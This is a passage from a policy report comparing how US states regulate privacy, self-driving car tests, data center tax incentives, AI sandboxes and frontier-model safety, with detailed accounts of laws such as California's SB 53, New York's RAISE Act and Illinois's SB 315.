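A federal law could replace these state laws, and the two parties have come close to agreeing on one. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. It gave Democrats a limited right for individuals to sue and Republicans preemption of most state privacy laws. A savings clause listed the state laws that would stay in force, including the Illinois biometric act, but the bill would have preempted most of California's comprehensive law. California's governor and privacy agency objected, and Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker and a Californian, never brought the bill to a vote of the full House.

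A second bipartisan attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, made less progress than the first. House Republican leaders opposed it, in part because it allowed private lawsuits, and the committee canceled its vote minutes before it was due to begin. The IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals, notes that both bills prompted disputes over preempting state law.

The disagreement is over whether federal law should be a floor, which would let states be stricter, or a ceiling, which would not. Companies would gain little from a floor because they would still have to follow California's and Maryland's laws. A ceiling would require California's members of Congress, who hold 52 of the 435 House seats, to give up protections that their voters approved. Members from Virginia or Kentucky would give up little, since a federal law is unlikely to be much weaker than their states'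 existing laws.

The latest major bill is the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans proposed in 2026. At a House subcommittee hearing on the bill on June 3, Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce testified that small businesses were struggling with different rules in different states, and said of the bill's approach that "the model is proven", according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). The bill's backers presented it as an extension of the laws that nearly two dozen states already had, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*, while opponents said it favored companies over consumers.

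Hawaii's consumer protection office also opposes the bill. Hawaii has no comprehensive privacy law, so the bill would give its residents new rights. But the office objects that a federal ceiling would stop the state from passing a stronger law as technology changes, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act saying it would limit state from enacting* (2026). The bill had not become law by September, when Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) counted 49 federal privacy bills.

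The spread of Virginia's model has helped supporters of a federal ceiling. In 2019, a federal bill with similar terms would have looked like an attempt by companies to get rid of California's law. Supporters of such a bill can now say that it reflects what legislators in both parties have chosen across the country.

### A race up, a race down or a weaker template?

The case for a race to the top starts with the spread of these laws. No state had a comprehensive privacy law before 2018, but by June 2026 states with roughly half the country's population had passed one, and none had repealed it. Most of the laws require companies to honor browser opt-out signals, a requirement California enforced first. Maryland has gone further than California. Amazon probably would not have drafted a privacy bill for Virginia if California had not made some regulation seem inevitable. Carmakers turned to Congress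 in the 1960s for the same reason.

The best evidence for a race to the bottom is that legislators had a stronger law available but mostly chose one that a regulated company had written. Utah and Iowa then passed weaker laws than Virginia's, and Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, cited the state's reputation with business when he vetoed a stricter bill. But a weak privacy law does very little to attract or keep companies, because it does not exempt them from California's law when they serve Californians. Scott may have been less worried about companies moving out than about Vermont's own small businesses or companies that might stop serving the state.

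Convergence on a weaker template best describes the record. States copied a text that was already available and had business support, then slowly improved it, much as Magnuson would expect. Companies shaped the result through lobbying and did not need to threaten to leave. They extended inexpensive measures, such as a link in a page footer, beyond the states that required them, but more often limited the expensive rights to people whose laws required them.

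It is harder to estimate how much protection people lost because of the template, since some states might have passed nothing without it. In Washington State, supporters of individuals' right to sue refused to accept a bill that left it out, and the state still has no comprehensive privacy law, though it has one of the strictest health data laws in the country.

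## Self-driving tests and data centers, where states compete for AI operations

Companies can avoid a state's rules on road tests, construction and equipment taxes by testing their cars or building their next data center in another state, whereas moving did not let them escape state privacy laws. If states undercut one another over AI, they should be most likely to do so over self-driving tests and data centers.

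### Uber's week in San Francisco

On December 14, 2016, Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee at the wheel who could take over. California had required a permit for such tests since 2014. A permit cost $150, and 20 companies had one, including Google and Tesla. Permit holders had to carry $5 million in insurance, report crashes, and tell the state each year how often a human had taken over from the software.

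Uber had not applied for a permit, arguing that the rule covered only cars that could drive with nobody controlling or monitoring them, and that its Volvos worked more like a Tesla on Autopilot, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed, and on December 21 it revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day Uber put the cars on trucks bound for Arizona. Arizona registered self-driving cars like any others and required no special permit, as Somerville and Sage (2016) reported in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*.

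*Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (Galvan, 2016) reports that Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had spent those two days promoting his state on social media as an alternative. Automotive Fleet reported that Ducey said Arizona welcomed the cars "with open arms and wide open roads" and accused California of holding back innovation with bureaucracy. He had signed an executive order supporting self-driving tests in 2015.

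This was at least partly forum-shopping, but Fortune (2016) noted that Uber already had operations in Arizona, so it may have planned to test there anyway. Uber probably objected to the reporting that came with California's permit, since the $150 fee cannot have mattered to a company of its size. Within three months it accepted the reporting too. It obtained a California permit for two cars in March 2017 and returned to San Francisco's streets, though Arizona remained a much larger test site.

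### The Tempe crash and Arizona's response

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its computer was driving, and the employee at the wheel was looking down at a phone. Federal investigators put most of the blame on that employee and on Uber's poor safety management. They also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor.

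Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and in May Uber closed its Arizona operation, cutting about 300 jobs. Other companies could keep testing. Less than three weeks before the crash, Ducey had signed an order that let companies run cars with no human driver if they confirmed in writing that they met certain conditions, including that the cars could stop safely if the system failed. He left that order in place, and in 2021 the legislature put much the same approach into law. Arizona did not adopt anything like California's permits.

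Nobody can say whether California's rules would have prevented the crash, since they also let one employee, who might be distracted, supervise a car. But they would have given officials more information about how the cars were performing. Arizona both courted the tests and bore the harm, and Revesz expected a state in that position to weigh the costs properly. Ducey may have weighed them and still preferred light rules, but a state that collects little information about tests has trouble knowing the costs.

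### Did strict California lose the industry?

| State | What a company needs to carry passengers without a driver | Where driverless services ran in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | DMV permits for testing and deployment, then permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers | San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles |
| Arizona | Written confirmation that the cars meet state conditions, and a permit to run a ride service | Phoenix area |
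| Texas | DMV authorization, required since May 2026 | Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio |

Arizona got the first large public service in October 2020, when Waymo, Google's sister company, opened fully driverless rides to the public around Phoenix. San Francisco had no paid driverless rides until 2022, when General Motors' subsidiary Cruise received permission, and Waymo could not charge for them there until August 2023. California's rules probably account for some of the delay, but Phoenix's wide, dry suburban streets are also easier for a computer to drive on.

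California did not lose the industry, however. By late 2025, about 1,700 of Waymo's roughly 2,500 cars in service were in California, compared with some 500 around Phoenix and 200 in Austin. Waymo also kept its headquarters in Mountain View, California.

A company can test a car on almost any road, but it can sell rides in San Francisco only by driving there. While companies were mainly testing, they could choose the state with the lightest rules and give up very little. Once they had a service to sell, they accepted California's permits to reach its passengers. The connecting factor stayed the same, because each state regulated cars on its own roads, but avoiding California now meant giving up those passengers.

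Freight developed differently. California barred tests of self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, and developers concentrated in Texas, where Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in 2025. A truck developer can choose where to start operating, and Texas has enough freight to support a business without California. Also in 2025, California proposed rules that would allow self-driving trucks above that weight.

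Tesla has also offered different services in Texas and California. In early 2026 it was carrying some passengers in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat, while in the Bay Area, where it lacked the permits for a driverless service, it used human drivers. This product splitting costs Tesla little because the cars are already in separate cities.

California's enforcement has affected other states at least once. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented what happened. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service in every state, including Arizona and Texas, where officials had not ordered it to stop. General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, gave up on the business the following year.

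Texas has since moved some way toward California. A 2017 law had let companies run driverless cars with little more than registration, insurance and a device to record data, and it stopped cities from adding their own rules. In 2025 the legislature required companies to get state authorization, which the DMV can suspend if the cars endanger the public. Texas tightened its rules as more companies were arriving, the opposite of what you would expect in a race to the bottom.

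### Tax exemptions for data centers

Data centers are a better candidate for a race because most of their customers do not care which state they are in. A chatbot running on a server in Texas or Virginia can answer a question from Los Angeles. By 2026, 38 states offered data centers tax incentives, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). The usual incentive exempts servers, cooling equipment and backup generators from sales tax. States ask for few jobs in return. Texas requires a qualifying data center to create at least 20 jobs, whereas Delaware required 100 from each out-of-state bank in 1981.

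The exemptions have cost far more than legislators expected. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other market in the world, legislative auditors put the cost at $928 million in fiscal 2023. By fiscal 2025 it had reached $1.6 billion, about 16 times the state's early annual projections, according to Bloomberg Government. Texas forecast in 2023 that it would give up about $130 million in 2025, but the actual figure passed $1 billion, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. At the state's 6.25% tax rate, that implies more than $16 billion of tax-free purchases in one year.

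Legislators had promised to exempt whatever qualifying companies bought from tax, with no limit on the total, and then AI made the equipment much more expensive. In Illinois, for example, the number of projects with the exemption rose from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024, according to Fortune (2026), and Bloomberg Government reports that the annual cost rose from $10 million to $370 million over the program's first four years. If the two sets of figures cover the same period, the cost per project rose about eightfold. Fourteen states do not disclose how much revenue they lose to data center tax breaks, according to a study by the watchdog group Good Jobs First, covered by States Newsroom in *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

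The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that these exemptions are not subsidies, because states nearly always, and rightly, exempt business equipment from sales tax, and data centers get the same treatment. Economists generally prefer to tax what consumers buy rather than the machines used to make it, since a tax on machines ends up hidden in prices. If the exemptions are just sound tax policy, 38 states have converged on a good rule. But in Texas a data center has to apply, invest at least $200 million and meet the job requirement, while a small company that buys its own servers usually pays the tax. A state that wanted only to stop taxing equipment would not need those conditions, so the exemption is at least partly a bid for large projects.

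### Whether the exemptions changed where companies build

Uptime Institute's *US states rethink tax breaks amid rising scrutiny and costs* (2026) calls tax incentives a key factor in where large operators build or expand. This is an observation from a group that advises the industry, but a rough calculation makes it plausible. Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts and holds $3 billion of servers. A 6% sales tax on the servers would cost the owner $180 million. Running constantly, the data center would use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so each cent off the price of a kilowatt-hour would save about $8.8 million a year. Over five years, roughly the life of the servers, a state that taxed them would have to offer electricity about four cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper to match a state that exempted them.

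That calculation assumes both states can supply the power. If the state that charges the tax can connect the building next year and the other needs four years, the owner may prefer to pay the tax rather than leave billions of dollars of equipment idle. Exemptions should therefore matter most between states with similar access to power.

State auditors disagree widely about how much the exemptions achieve. Virginia's estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using its exemption would not have come to the state without it. Georgia's estimated in 2022 that about 30% of its data center investment would not have come without the exemption. Neither could observe what the same companies would have built without the exemption, so both estimates depend heavily on judgment. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed research on business incentives of all kinds and concluded that they probably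 change between 2% and 25% of the location decisions they reward. The share for data centers may well be above that range, because equipment makes up much of their cost and they can be built in many places.

Even if Virginia's 90% is right, it does not show that the exemptions produced many more data centers nationwide. Virginia might lose most of its new projects if it alone charged the tax, because companies could build in Ohio or Georgia instead. If every state charged it, few companies could find a cheaper state, and most would still build. Each state can therefore be right that its own exemption attracts investment, while the states together give up billions in revenue for very little additional investment. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier table of payoffs, with tax revenue in place of strict rules.

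### States withdraw their offers

Some states have nevertheless begun to withdraw their data center incentives. Minnesota repealed its sales-tax exemption for the electricity that data centers use, which the AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Limit Corporate Tax Exemptions* presents as a model. Of the 38 states with incentives, 28 considered bills in 2026 to reduce or end them. The National Taxpayers Union notes that Virginia's legislature finished its regular session without a budget because of a dispute over the state's exemption.

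Governors acted without waiting for legislators. Ohio's Mike DeWine paused exemptions for new projects, Nebraska's Jim Pillen ended access to the state's incentives by executive order, and Illinois's JB Pritzker stopped the processing of new agreements from July 1, according to Thomson Reuters. Massachusetts delayed accepting applications for its exemption. New York went furthest, becoming the first state to halt construction of large new data centers.

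Texas has also become less welcoming to data centers. In June 2026 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called on legislators to regulate the industry, a move that Martinez (2026), in *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*, described as striking in a state proud of its business climate. Two months later the state was preparing to audit up to 300 projects, most of them proposed data centers. The grid operator had already planned some audits, but Abbott's order changed the timetable and added requirements, according to Cobler (2026) in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*.

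Companies can still choose among states as easily as before, so the connecting factor does not explain the change. States now expect to gain less from attracting a data center, because a finished one employs few people and residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise. If legislators come to see very little value in new data centers, they have no reason to undercut other states.

A bill signed in April 2026 ended Washington State's tax exemption for replacement servers at existing data centers, Uptime Institute reports. Owners cannot easily move those data centers, so the state is less likely to lose them by taxing their new servers. The Stanford Review warned of states exploiting sunk investments in this way. The owners might call it a broken promise, and companies choosing sites may now trust Washington's offers less. Ohio instead paused exemptions only for new projects, which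 can still go to another state. If many do, Ohio's next governor will face pressure to bring the exemption back.

### The sandboxes in Utah and Texas

States also compete by offering relief from rules. A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under supervision while the state suspends or adjusts a rule that would otherwise block it. State governments have reasons to like sandboxes. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analyzed the reports of 18 state AI committees and found that the reports emphasized AI's benefits more than its risks.

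Utah's program is small and mostly medical. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists five companies with pilots. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI handle prescription refills, Nolla Health treats acne, and Expect Fitness offers pelvic floor therapy. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes earlier agreements with ElizaChat, a mental health app for teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions. In total, seven companies have taken part since 2024, though not all at once. In October 2026 the office signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

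Doctronic's agreement protects it from enforcement of professional licensing rules while its AI decides on refills for 192 low-risk drugs, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. At first, a physician reviews every refill. The AI can act alone on a group of drugs only after it has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the change.

Nolla's AI can issue a first prescription, but only for acne creams and similar treatments. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician checks its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In early October, August AI and Expect Fitness had not started their pilots.

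The relief is narrow. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires the company to obey every federal, state and local law that the contract does not expressly change. Patients can still sue for malpractice. According to the office's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*, an agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice or end it at any time. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal law, so Nolla's product may still need approval as a medical device.

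Utah is relaxing its medical licensing rules here, which would exist even if no state had passed an AI law. The relief applies only to patients in Utah. A company does not have to move its headquarters there to use it, and moving would not let the company prescribe in Nevada. But a company could use good results from a small trial in Utah to persuade other states to change their licensing laws. Whether those changes would weaken protection depends on how well the AI does compared with the care patients get now, including those who get none.

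Texas has a broader program on paper. Its AI act, in force since January 2026, requires the state's Department of Information Resources to create a sandbox where companies can test AI without a state license or registration, according to the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*. Tests can last up to 36 months, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Utah's limit is the same if a company gets both extensions. The department must consult a new AI council, but the state had not yet appointed its members when the department's director, Tony Sauerhoff, updated the department's board in 2026. Government Technology's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*, which covers that update, names no company in the program. The six agencies in its headline are using a separate sandbox for the public sector.

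### Do AI companies move their headquarters to escape regulation?

Some technology companies have left California, but AI law does not explain the best-known moves. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021, after Elon Musk fought local officials over the pandemic closure of its factory and complained about housing costs and lack of space. Two years later, Tesla opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. When Musk said in 2024 that SpaceX and X would move to Texas, he cited a California law on schools and children's gender identity.

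Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software, is a harder case. It moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026, four months before Colorado's law on high-stakes AI decisions was due to take effect. Its announcement gave no reason. If the company hoped to avoid the law, the move was unlikely to work, because the law covered developers that did business in Colorado wherever they were based.

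Taxes give founders and employees a stronger reason to leave. California taxes personal income at up to 13.3%, while Texas and Florida do not tax it. But California generally taxes a company's profits according to the share of its sales made in the state, so a developer that moves to Austin and keeps its Californian customers owes California about as much corporate tax as before.

Access to electricity explains where AI companies build data centers better than it explains where they keep their headquarters. OpenAI stayed in San Francisco while its partners built a huge data center for it in Abilene, Texas. Musk's xAI was based in the Bay Area when it chose Memphis, where it found an empty factory and could get electricity quickly. For a second Memphis data center, it installed gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators let temporary turbines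 run for up to a year without an air permit. xAI gained from choosing that location, but the advantage came from pollution law rather than AI law.

| Rule | What changes if a developer moves from San Francisco to Austin |
|---|---|
| Road tests | Texas rules apply to tests it moves to Texas |
| Building permits, power connections and equipment taxes | Texas rules apply to its new facilities |
| Income tax and employment law | Texas rules apply to most employees who relocate |
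| State tax on company profits | Little, if its customers stay the same |
| AI duties owed to users in California | Nothing |

Employment law can matter a good deal to an AI developer. California refuses to enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, while Texas enforces reasonable ones, so a company that moved its researchers from San Francisco to Austin might find it easier to keep them. But if the company already had customers in Texas, the move would not bring it under new AI rules. Texas's *H.B. No. 149* defines a developer as someone whose system is "offered, sold, leased, given, or otherwise provided in this state", which covers the company even while it is based in San Francisco.

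A threat to leave can still give a company bargaining power, as Wu's argument suggests. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. In October, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, decided not to oppose the restructuring and listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won. The commitment did not extend the reach of the state's AI laws, but Bonta evidently thought the headquarters was worth bargaining for.

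## Frontier-model safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

In 2025 California became the first state to enact a safety law for frontier models, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the three laws together have created "a de facto national compliance standard". The laws may have changed less than that suggests, because the leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before any state required it.

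### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would have required their developers to keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

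OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI warned that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, so developers could not avoid it by moving away. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

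Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes his argument that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then commissioned the expert report on frontier AI that came out in June 2025.

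Wiener tailored his next bill, SB 53, to win Newsom's support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). The bill had no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing dangerous models. Legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, says lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

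California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

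With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. But the law does not set a minimum level of safety. The developer writes its own standard and can be fined for departing from it or making misleading statements about it.

### New York copies California

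New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memo, she objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, and replaced much of the text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's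 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York also copied the California legislature's findings. California's law declares that the state is leading the world in AI "through companies large and small". The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amendments, declares the same of New York in the same words.

New York kept or added several duties that California lacks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay for its work. The office can write rules, including ones that require companies to report or publish more.

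### Illinois adds audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Illinois House had passed it unanimously, according to Varona's *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (2026). The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the law as modeled on those of California and New York.

The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an annual audit. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor and give it unredacted documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary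 and a redacted copy.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that audits confirm whether companies comply with "their own standards". The auditor does not have to test the models or judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer that promised little could pass by keeping its promises.

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before carrying out any audit needed for compliance with California law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls the laws new audit requirements, but a California State Senate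 press release describes SB 813's framework as voluntary. SB 53 still does not require frontier developers to get an audit.

### The enacted laws side by side

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Same | Same |
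| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, with more detail | Publish and follow, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and fees | None | Every two years, with a share of costs | Every year, with a share of costs |
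| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents and publish basic information about each new model. But in all three states, the attorney general can seek these penalties only from large developers, so a small company could miss a reporting deadline without risking a fine under these laws.

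### Which duties rose and which fell

The enacted laws have mostly become stricter from one state to the next. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California and tripled the maximum penalty for repeat violations. Illinois kept those changes, restored the whistleblower protections that New York had left out, and added an audit requirement. Its one large concession was to give developers until 2028 to adopt a framework.

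The bills weakened as they moved through the California and New York legislatures. SB 53 dropped the 72-hour reporting deadline and yearly audit that were in SB 1047. New York's drafts included audits and whistleblower protections, which MultiState notes are missing from the final law. CSIS finds the same pattern across six state bills. The strictest versions failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

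Some provisions that California rejected later became law in other states. New York adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has now adopted both the deadline and the annual audit. Under a single national legislature, a provision that failed in 2024 might not have been reconsidered for years. None of the three states has enacted the requirement to be able to shut a model down. But in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that include such a "kill switch", according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

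Most of the common features are deliberate. New York adopted California's definitions so that its law would match, and Illinois took the same thresholds and list of framework topics. CSIS attributes the wider similarity to "coevolution", meaning that many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on both the state bills and European rules. The 10^26-operation figure came from an executive order President Biden signed in 2023.

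There is little sign here of states undercutting one another to attract developers. New York weakened its bill to match a California law that already applied to the same companies, so the change could not have drawn a developer away from California. Worry about losing companies may have contributed to the 2024 veto, given OpenAI's warning and Newsom's reference to the 32 companies. Two years later, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) again counted 32 of the top 50 AI companies in the state, this time as evidence that regulation and growth are compatible.

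### Why one framework serves every state

Kevin Frazier argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that AI developers cannot make a separate product for one state, as pig farmers can. When California set minimum standards for the pens of animals whose meat is sold there, farmers could build different pens for that market. Training a second frontier model for one state would take months and could cost a billion dollars, so Frazier worries that a state that regulates training also regulates the model everyone else uses.

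The three enacted laws require documents and procedures but do not tell developers how to train their models, so developers have no reason to train a second one. The documents and procedures are also hard to vary by state, because a company has to test a model for dangerous abilities only once, however many states it sells in, and anyone in the country can read the results on its website. In the earlier model of the firm's choice, following a strict rule everywhere cost 5 and following it in one state cost 2. For a safety framework, the two costs are about the same, and writing a separate framework for each state would only add work.

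An Illinois audit will reach beyond Illinois for the same reason. The auditor will examine how the company follows a framework that covers its models nationally, and the published report will be just as informative to someone in Ohio. Illinois has less than 4% of the country's population, but a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, spread evenly across the US population, would still lose about $19 million a year by leaving the state. Leaving would make sense only if an audit cost more than that.

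Developers can confine some duties to the states that impose them. They can report an incident to New York after three days and to California after fifteen. They register and pay fees only in New York and Illinois, and they may be able to limit whistleblower notices to employees whom a state's law covers.

Developers could also withhold a model from a state, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a new model out of the European Union. That matters most for the kind of rule New York dropped, which bans the release of a model the state considers too dangerous. The developer can still release the model in the other forty-nine states, so the ban only partly protects people in the strict state, because someone elsewhere could use the model in an attack that harms them.

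SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model, and its text does not require any link to California. A court would probably require one, which the leading American developers have through their offices or users. New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, a limit that MultiState thinks may help it withstand legal challenges.

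### Safety frameworks before the laws

California's SB 53 may mostly have required what companies were already doing. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That month, leading AI companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish such frameworks. The text of SB 53 states that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as best practice, and New York's law repeats the point.

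These early frameworks already applied nationwide. They covered a company's most capable models and did not limit testing or safeguards to users in any particular state. A researcher who looked only at developers' websites would find California's requirements met across the country in 2026, but would have found much the same in 2024.

European law is another possible cause. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Act's threshold for these duties is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Act covers more kinds of harm. Before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed the EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply with the Act. But the code came too late to have caused the frameworks of 2023 and 2024, and it mainly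 requires companies to give documents to European regulators, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish documents.

SB 53's clearest effect is that a developer can no longer quietly abandon its framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53, saying that much of it reflected practices it had followed for years, and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. Two months later it revised the voluntary policy and dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. SB 53 did not prevent this. A developer can change even its compulsory framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

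The law probably matters more for developers that would otherwise publish little. Meta refused to sign the European code, but California's requirement applies to it anyway once it trains a large enough model. CSIS concludes, from May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, that only OpenAI and xAI had models above the threshold. That count is probably too low, since developers rarely disclose how much computation they use and Anthropic has published a framework to comply with the law.

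### What the developers asked for

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California adopted only a small part of this idea, allowing state officials to recognize federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's own. A separate Illinois bill would have accepted both of OpenAI's proposed substitutes for its safety-protocol requirement. Meta also lobbied over SB 53, while Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final vote.

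Opponents in New York also turned to elections. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the assembly member who sponsored RAISE. After Hochul negotiated the weaker version, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and called for a federal law.

OpenAI and Anthropic then supported SB 315 in Illinois, while trade groups objected to its audit and liability provisions, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. OpenAI also backed California's two auditor laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, arguing that a separate California regime would add to regulatory fragmentation, Xinhua reported.

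This is roughly what Vogel would predict of developers that already test their models and employ outside evaluators. They also have reason to want each new state to copy the last, since complying with a fourth identical law costs much less than complying with a fourth different one. Supporting modest state laws may also help them get a modest federal law. On the day Newsom signed the auditor laws, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act reuses many of the duties in the state laws.

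### xAI's challenge over training data

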